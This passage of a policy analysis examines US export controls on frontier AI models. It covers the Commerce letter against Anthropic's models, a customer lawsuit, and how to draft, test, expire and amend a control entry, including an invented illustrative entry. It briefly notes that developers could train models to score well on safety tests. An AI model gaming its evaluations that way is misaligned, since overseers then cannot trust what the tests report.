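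The Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and the company was contesting the designation in court. Some observers suspected that officials had singled the company out. The evidence does not establish a motive, but published criteria applied to several companies would have made that suspicion easier to dismiss.

### Congress and the court

Four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026). They asked whether the department had followed the process in section 4817, what evidence it had of a military-intelligence risk, and who had carried out the technical evaluations. They also asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the licence requirement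 lifted. The members cited the wrong paragraph for the public comment requirement, which is in section 4817(a)(2)(C).

At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone. Another Democrat, Ami Bera, asked how officials could make the next developer cooperate voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now know the Bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the testing arrangements in the June executive order. His answer supports the Center for American Progress's claim, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, that these arrangements are voluntary "in name only".

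An Anthropic customer, rather than Anthropic itself, sued the government over the letter. Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, filed the suit in federal court in Washington on 23 June. It asked the judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction, The Next Web (2026) reports. Legion argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, among other laws, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The company also raised the argument about informational materials.

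Published accounts of the case date from June and record no ruling. Commerce withdrew the requirement a week after the filing, so there was no longer an order to suspend. Courts often dismiss a case once the dispute has ended. Legion could answer that Commerce has reserved the right to reimpose the requirement, but the withdrawal made it less likely that a judge would decide whether hosted access is an export.

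### The letter against the six tests

The control's main strength was speed. Commerce imposed it three days after the launch and ended it 18 days later, far faster than the export control groups can change their lists. Commerce could act this quickly because it did not have to get other governments' agreement or change any published text.

It is less clear whether the licence requirement tracked the harm. Officials looked at what the models could do, which is more relevant to cyber attacks than the number of operations used to train them. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software weaknesses better than any other model. But a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards reportedly triggered the requirement, and if Anthropic's tests are right, it exposed only capabilities that uncontrolled models also have. In that case, a control based on that finding should have covered those models too,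 or neither of Anthropic's.

The same evidence suggests that anyone who wanted only the results in Amazon's report could easily have used another model. GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, the latter from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, were both available. There may have been no equal substitute for the full abilities of Mythos 5, so keeping that model from hostile users could still have had some value. Over time, foreign customers might also have moved to other suppliers. William Reinsch, a former head of export controls at Commerce, warns in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that overly strict American controls encouraged foreign competition in satellites, night vision equipment and high-performance computers.

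The letter severely disrupted ordinary trade. It restricted foreign persons, but American customers also lost access, including people using the models to defend computer systems. The letter named the products it covered, but Anthropic could not check users' nationality, which determined whether they needed a licence. An exporter of machine tools has an invoice and a delivery address, while a model provider may have only an email address and a payment card.

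Naming the products also made it certain that Fable 5 was covered, but competent lawyers could still disagree about whether answering a question was an export. Other developers had less guidance. On the day that Commerce allowed Mythos 5 to return to selected users, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, without having received a letter. OpenAI could not tell from Anthropic's letter what result would have led to one of its own. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could have published the technical parameters of concern in a temporary category on the control list, where every developer could read them.

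## Drafting and maintaining a control on frontier AI

When Mayer Brown suggested that the Commerce Department publish the technical parameters behind its concerns about Anthropic's models, the firm was in effect asking for a definition. A drafter must settle seven things in order, because each choice limits the later ones: the harm, the object under control, an easily applied first filter, the test that decides, the end uses that always need a licence, the point at which control ends, and the procedure for changing the numbers. A drafter who begins with a number such as 10^26 operations cannot tell whether it is the right one.

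### Naming the harm

Gupta and Reddie propose a definition of AI weaponisation that does not depend on compute. It covers AI systems that are deliberately used, or are immediately able, to cause physical, digital or psychological harm or to give one side an asymmetric advantage in a conflict. It also covers systems that materially help someone do these things by reducing the skill, time or resources required. Because ability is enough, officials do not have to prove intent. To protect research, the definition excludes systems that would need substantial changes before they could be used in these ways, such as a crop-monitoring model that someone would have to retrain to recognise military targets.

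A definition based on asymmetric advantage works better as a statement of policy than as an entry on a control list. Gupta and Reddie count logistics optimisation among the uses that can give such an advantage, so a company that sells route-planning software could not easily tell whether it needed a licence.

The alternative is to write a separate entry for each harm. Chemical and biological weapons are the easiest place to start, because treaties already prohibit them. States agree much less about other military uses. SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms control, notes that after many years of discussion they have still not codified which military applications of AI deserve especially strict control. An entry for cyber attacks is difficult to write because the ability to find a software flaw is equally useful to the people who repair it.

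### Choosing the object

| Object | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | They are physical, and few companies make them | The control does little about a model that already exists |
| Weights | Sending the file abroad is an export in the ordinary sense | One leaked or published copy defeats the control |
| Hosted access | The provider can close an account at any time | The legal basis is disputed, and providers often know little about users |
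| Outputs | Existing entries already cover some dangerous know-how | Nobody can classify millions of answers in advance |

An essay in Just Security argues that the American rules on controlled information suit "discrete transfers of static information between known parties", whereas a model produces new answers on demand for people who may be anonymous. Model outputs are therefore a poor choice for a new control-list entry to cover.

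A control-list entry suits model weights because the exporter is transferring a specific file, usually to a known recipient. An end-use rule works better for hosted access, since the provider keeps the model and can act when it learns something about a particular user.

Drafters could also control training data or the learning algorithm. SIPRI thinks basic algorithms would seldom count as "required" technology because they have so many other uses. Labelled data are more promising because the labels often show what the model is for. Many arms manufacturers commission their own data sets, which makes it easier to show that a targeting model was specially designed for a weapon. The training data for a general-purpose model provide no such evidence, so a control-list entry for one needs a different basis.

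### Filtering and testing

A filter should use facts that the developer already knows, such as how much compute it used for training and whether the training data included the genomes of dangerous viruses or another model's answers. A drafter can use several filters together if a model caught by one only has to be tested.

The test needs more detail than any AI law has given it. Gupta and Reddie would specify the data, the performance measure, the conditions of use and the hardware. They also want tests of what a model can do, whereas the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark mainly measures hazardous knowledge. A legal test would also have to state who the human users are, what they are compared with, how large an improvement counts and how much effort the testers must make.

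Developers know their models best but have a stake in the test results. Gupta and Reddie therefore propose that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation design the tests and run them at a secure, publicly funded computing facility. They concede that the facility could become a bottleneck and that developers could train models to do well on the tests.

A failed test need not lead automatically to a ban. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the United States lacks both a trusted evaluation process and proportionate remedies. For example, a licence could allow sales to vetted buyers or require the developer to store the weights in a secure facility.

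### End use, expiry and review

An end-use clause covers models that the filter or the test misses. The drafter has to choose whether actual knowledge, reasonable suspicion or official notice triggers it. A duty based on suspicion could require a provider with millions of accounts to do a great deal of investigation, while official notice works only if the government knows about the user. SIPRI suggests extending military end-use controls to more high-risk destinations and users, including cases where a model might contribute to serious human rights violations.

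A control can end on a fixed date, when comparable models become available elsewhere, or when the developer publishes the weights. A fixed date forces officials to justify renewal, but a useful control may lapse because they were busy. An availability rule adjusts to what is available elsewhere, but somebody has to compare the models. Ending control on publication is the simplest option, but it leaves the decision to the developer.

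Legislatures have more authority to change numerical thresholds, but agencies can act faster. The agency that issues a rule may not have written it. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote its November rule on remote access. A law that names the responsible office and requires it to publish its reasons would make such changes easier to challenge.

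### An illustrative entry

The entry below is invented, and no government has proposed it. It borrows 10^26 operations from existing laws. The other figures are placeholders.

> *Illustrative entry: weights of AI models*
>
> 1. An exporter needs a licence to send abroad or publish the weights of a model that crosses a filter in paragraph 2 and meets the test in paragraph 3.
> 2. A model crosses a filter if it (a) took at least 10^26 operations to train, counting those used for fine-tuning and generating synthetic data; (b) took at least 10^21 operations to train and was trained on the genomes of listed human or animal viruses; (c) was trained mainly on the output of a model that meets the test; or (d) is named in a written notice from the authority that gives reasons.
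> 3. A model meets the test if, without its safeguards, it gives novices or specialists material help towards a chemical or biological weapon that could kill thousands, compared with similar people who have the internet and any published model. A designated laboratory reports within 45 days. It publishes its method and pass mark but not its questions. If it misses the deadline, the exporter may proceed.
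> 4. Whatever the test result, a supplier needs a licence to provide a model, access to one or help with one if the supplier knows, or the authority has told it, that the user is working on a weapon described in paragraph 3.
> 5. To stop a developer from publishing, the authority must ask a court for an order within 30 days of the laboratory's report. Otherwise the developer may publish.
> 6. Paragraph 1 does not apply to weights that anyone can already download.
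> 7. The figures in paragraph 2 expire after 12 months unless the authority renews or changes them in a published rule that gives reasons.

Paragraph 5 would change American practice, because the export regulations generally do not apply to published software. They do already apply to certain published files that are ready to produce a gun on a 3D printer.

### Five invented cases

The table compares this entry with two simpler ones. The compute-only entry covers every model trained with at least 10^26 operations. The capability-only entry uses the test in paragraph 3, without the comparison to published models, and has no filter. Both treat hosted access as an export, as the June letter did, and neither exempts published weights.

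| Case | Compute-only | Capability-only | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless translation model, 2 × 10^26 operations | Licence | No licence | No licence after a test |
| Virus model, 5 × 10^22 operations | No licence | Licence, if anyone tests it | Licence |
| Chemistry model distilled from a controlled one, 8 × 10^23 operations | No licence | Licence, if anyone tests it | Licence |
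| Dangerous foreign open-weight model, 3 × 10^26 operations | Licence to send on a public file | Licence to send on a public file | No licence without a known weapons use |
| Foreign hospital using a controlled model online, 2 × 10^26 operations | Licence | Licence | No licence |

Under the illustrative entry, the translation company may be delayed by up to 45 days and can then sell its model anywhere. The capability-only entry also gets this case right, but it gives no guidance on which models to test. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, hosts more than 200,000 text-generating models. A laboratory that tested ten a week would need about 385 years to test them all.

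A university group of six people built the virus model using one two-thousandth of the compute specified in the main threshold. Specialists make much faster progress with the model, but novices cannot interpret its output, so a test limited to novices would have cleared it. Under a capability-only entry, the group might never think to have the model tested. Under filter (b), it must do so because of the data it used. The filter will also delay some harmless vaccine research.

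The distilled model used less than a hundredth of the compute set as the main threshold and kept most of the original's ability in chemistry. If the developer had distilled only the original's ability to answer billing questions, filter (c) would still have sent the model to the laboratory, which would have cleared it. The filter depends on honest records, and a company that copied the original through fake user accounts is unlikely to disclose it. A company abroad may be outside the law's reach.

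Something close to the foreign open-weight case happened in June 2026. The Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download the day after Commerce sent its letter to Anthropic, Lawfare reports. Requiring an American to get a licence before forwarding such a file would not keep it from the recipient. The foreign release also affects which domestic models are controlled, because paragraph 3 compares each model with what is already public. A domestic model that offers no more help than the foreign one no longer meets the test. Refusing to export it would protect nobody, though it may seem perverse that releasing one dangerous model lifts the control on another. Domestic safety laws could still apply to the domestic model.

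In the last case the weights stay on the provider's server and the hospital receives only answers, so paragraph 1 does not apply. If the provider learns that another account belongs to a front company for a chemical weapons programme, paragraph 4 requires a licence. Neither simpler entry could distinguish the hospital from the front company, because both use the same model.

### Once the weights are public

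Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights when they publish them, and that export controls can then work "only at the right chokepoints". The plausible chokepoints are things that a person with the weights still needs, such as chips, rented computing power and expert help. The November rule on remote access applies at one of these points but would not restrict a model small enough to run on a laptop.

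*Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) considers putting the developers of Chinese open models on the Entity List and making companies that host the models liable for them. It describes the Chinese strategy as giving away the weights and selling the products around them. Measures against hosts could therefore reduce the developers' income and make the models less convenient to use, even though the weights would remain available.

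Governments have more influence before publication, but commentators disagree about how to use it. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that the US government's risk review should include open-weight models and that mandatory reviews need a ban on models that fail them. An essay in Just Security predicts that export controls on open models would be "porous and ineffective" and proposes matching each model's form of release to its risks. *Beyond the Binary* similarly recommends tiers of openness tied to a risk assessment.

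*Responsibility follows control* sets a stricter standard. It supports blocking a release only on extraordinary evidence, and only if product safeguards and rules on use could not prevent a serious danger in time. It accepts that the best argument for intervening is that publication is effectively irreversible. But evidence that strong may not exist before release, because tests can miss abilities that users later find.

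A delay has some value even if others eventually publish an equivalent model. *Beyond the Binary* cites a 2024 estimate from Epoch AI that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Controlling a closed model might give defenders roughly that long to prepare, or less if the gap has since narrowed.

### Free-speech limits

In the United States, stopping someone from publishing model weights may violate the First Amendment. In the nearest precedent, the State Department refused to let Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, share an encryption program he had written or a paper describing it. A district court held that both the paper and the source code were speech and that the restriction was an unconstitutional prior restraint, according to Lawfare. An appeals panel agreed in 1999, but the court withdrew that opinion to rehear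 the case. The government then relaxed its encryption rules, and the appeals court never settled the question.

People cannot read weights as they read source code, and opinions differ on how much that matters. One essay in Lawfare calls language models a form of "pure speech" and argues that restrictions on them should face the courts' strictest standard of review. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* replies that a model's answers are not well understood as communication from one human to another, so the law can regulate weights for what they do. It concedes that some laws on AI models could still be unconstitutional.

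Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech but wants any licensing system for them to include First Amendment protections anyway. The classic protections come from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about film censorship. A censor must decide quickly and go to court to justify a ban, and the court must rule promptly. Paragraph 5 of the illustrative entry follows this pattern. It slows the government somewhat and may force it to show a judge sensitive evidence, but the law would be more likely to survive if courts decide that weights are speech.

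### A temporary classification and two bills

Mayer Brown's proposal uses 0Y521, a holding category on the Commerce Control List for items that officials want to control but no existing entry covers. An item normally stays there for one year. The Bureau of Industry and Security can extend that twice, by a year each time, if the United States has proposed the control to the relevant international group. For any further extension, the Bureau's head must decide that it serves national security or foreign policy.

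In January 2020 the Bureau used the category for AI software that trains neural networks to recognise objects in satellite images. The entry listed several functions the software had to have, including an interface for marking examples, and did not mention compute. Such a list is much easier to write for a specialised program than for a general-purpose model.

A temporary entry for frontier models would be public and would expire, unlike another private letter. It would also respond to a call in Just Security for public guidance on the threat behind the Anthropic order and on how a developer can resolve it. *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026) reports that Kessler, the Bureau's head, told Congress in July that the June restrictions were a step towards objective standards across government. But the administration's review framework is still unpublished,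 and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that outsiders do not know, among other things, which models the framework covers.

A 0Y521 entry would not settle whether a customer's use of a hosted model is an export. The Remote Access Security Act could settle this by giving the Bureau power over remote access. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. Mayer Brown described it as pending on 30 June 2026, and it will lapse if it has not become law when the new Congress begins in January 2027. Even with this power, the Bureau would have to define which models it covered.

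The Cloud Security Act, introduced by two House members on 26 June, is more modest. *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (IANS, 2026) reports that it would let cloud companies voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries. That could supply some of the information an end-use clause needs, but careless or complicit providers would have no duty to report.

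Anthropic's own proposals, made in July, include tighter chip controls, action against large-scale copying of models, and mandatory safety tests for sufficiently powerful models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026) finds the company's cybersecurity concerns credible but warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies without stopping sophisticated attackers. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it has a commercial interest in limits on open ones, which is a reason to have someone else set the pass mark for the safety tests.

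### The case against controlling models

Some critics oppose controlling models at all. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that governments should abandon export controls that miss their aims and impose serious costs. It also argues for preserving a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools spread widely, and for relying on access providers to prevent misuse. Schiffer's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* (2026) argues that export controls can buy time but no longer determine which country leads in AI, and that limits on American open models help Chinese ones.

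Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) adds that Chinese laboratories are adapting to hardware limits, though it accepts that the controls restrict Chinese companies' computing resources. iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* reports that the cybersecurity experts who wrote to Lutnick in June called the restrictions on these models a unilateral disarmament of Western defenders, because other models already had comparable abilities.

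These arguments are persuasive against a broad control on cyber capability, where defenders need the same tools and substitutes exist. They are weaker against a narrow entry for a model that helps specialists build a mass-casualty weapon and has no public equivalent. In that case, a year's delay could be valuable, and governments could reasonably ask legitimate foreign buyers to identify themselves. Schiffer's point about leadership also concerns a different goal, since a control meant to keep a weapon from a terrorist group can succeed even if it has no effect on which country has the best AI industry.

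### Keeping the numbers current

An entry agreed in the Wassenaar Arrangement would bind exporters in many countries to similar rules, but any member can block it, as Russia did in 2022 and 2023. Governments that want to act anyway can coordinate their national lists. In September 2024 the United States introduced controls on quantum computers and chipmaking equipment, among other items, with a licence exception for countries that had adopted equivalent controls. Under Article 10 of the EU's dual-use regulation, a member state can require a licence for an item on another member's national list if its licensing authority has told the exporter that the item may be used in ways that threaten public security or human rights.

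These workarounds are faster than waiting for consensus, but exporters then have to check several lists, and buyers have a reason to look for the country with the shortest one.

Procedures for amending existing AI thresholds vary widely:

| Threshold | Who can change it | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 10^25 FLOP | European Commission | A delegated act, to which Parliament or the Council can object within three months, extendable by three |
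| California SB 53, 10^26 operations | State legislature | A new law; a state department recommends changes annually from 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act, 10^26 operations | State legislature | A new law; a state office recommends changes annually from 2028 |
| US chip performance | Bureau of Industry and Security | A published rule, which can take effect before public comment |
| US benchmark for cyber capability | Federal agencies | A classified process |

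The Bureau's procedure is by far the fastest of the public procedures. The remote-access rule took effect four days after the Bureau announced it. In January, the Bureau had relaxed its policy on chips for China through a final rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026). Speed helps when a threshold is out of date, but a company planning a data centre cannot easily prepare for rules that change twice in a year.

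Gupta and Reddie would tie threshold changes to evidence. If tests showed that a dangerous application ran on a cluster of mid-range chips, the Commerce Department would have to update its thresholds immediately. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, a filter of 10^26 operations would have to fall to about 3.5 × 10^25 after a year to cover the same performance, which would send many more models to the laboratory. If notices under paragraph 2(d) repeatedly revealed dangerous models below the filter, officials would have grounds to lower it or add a filter based on something other than compute.
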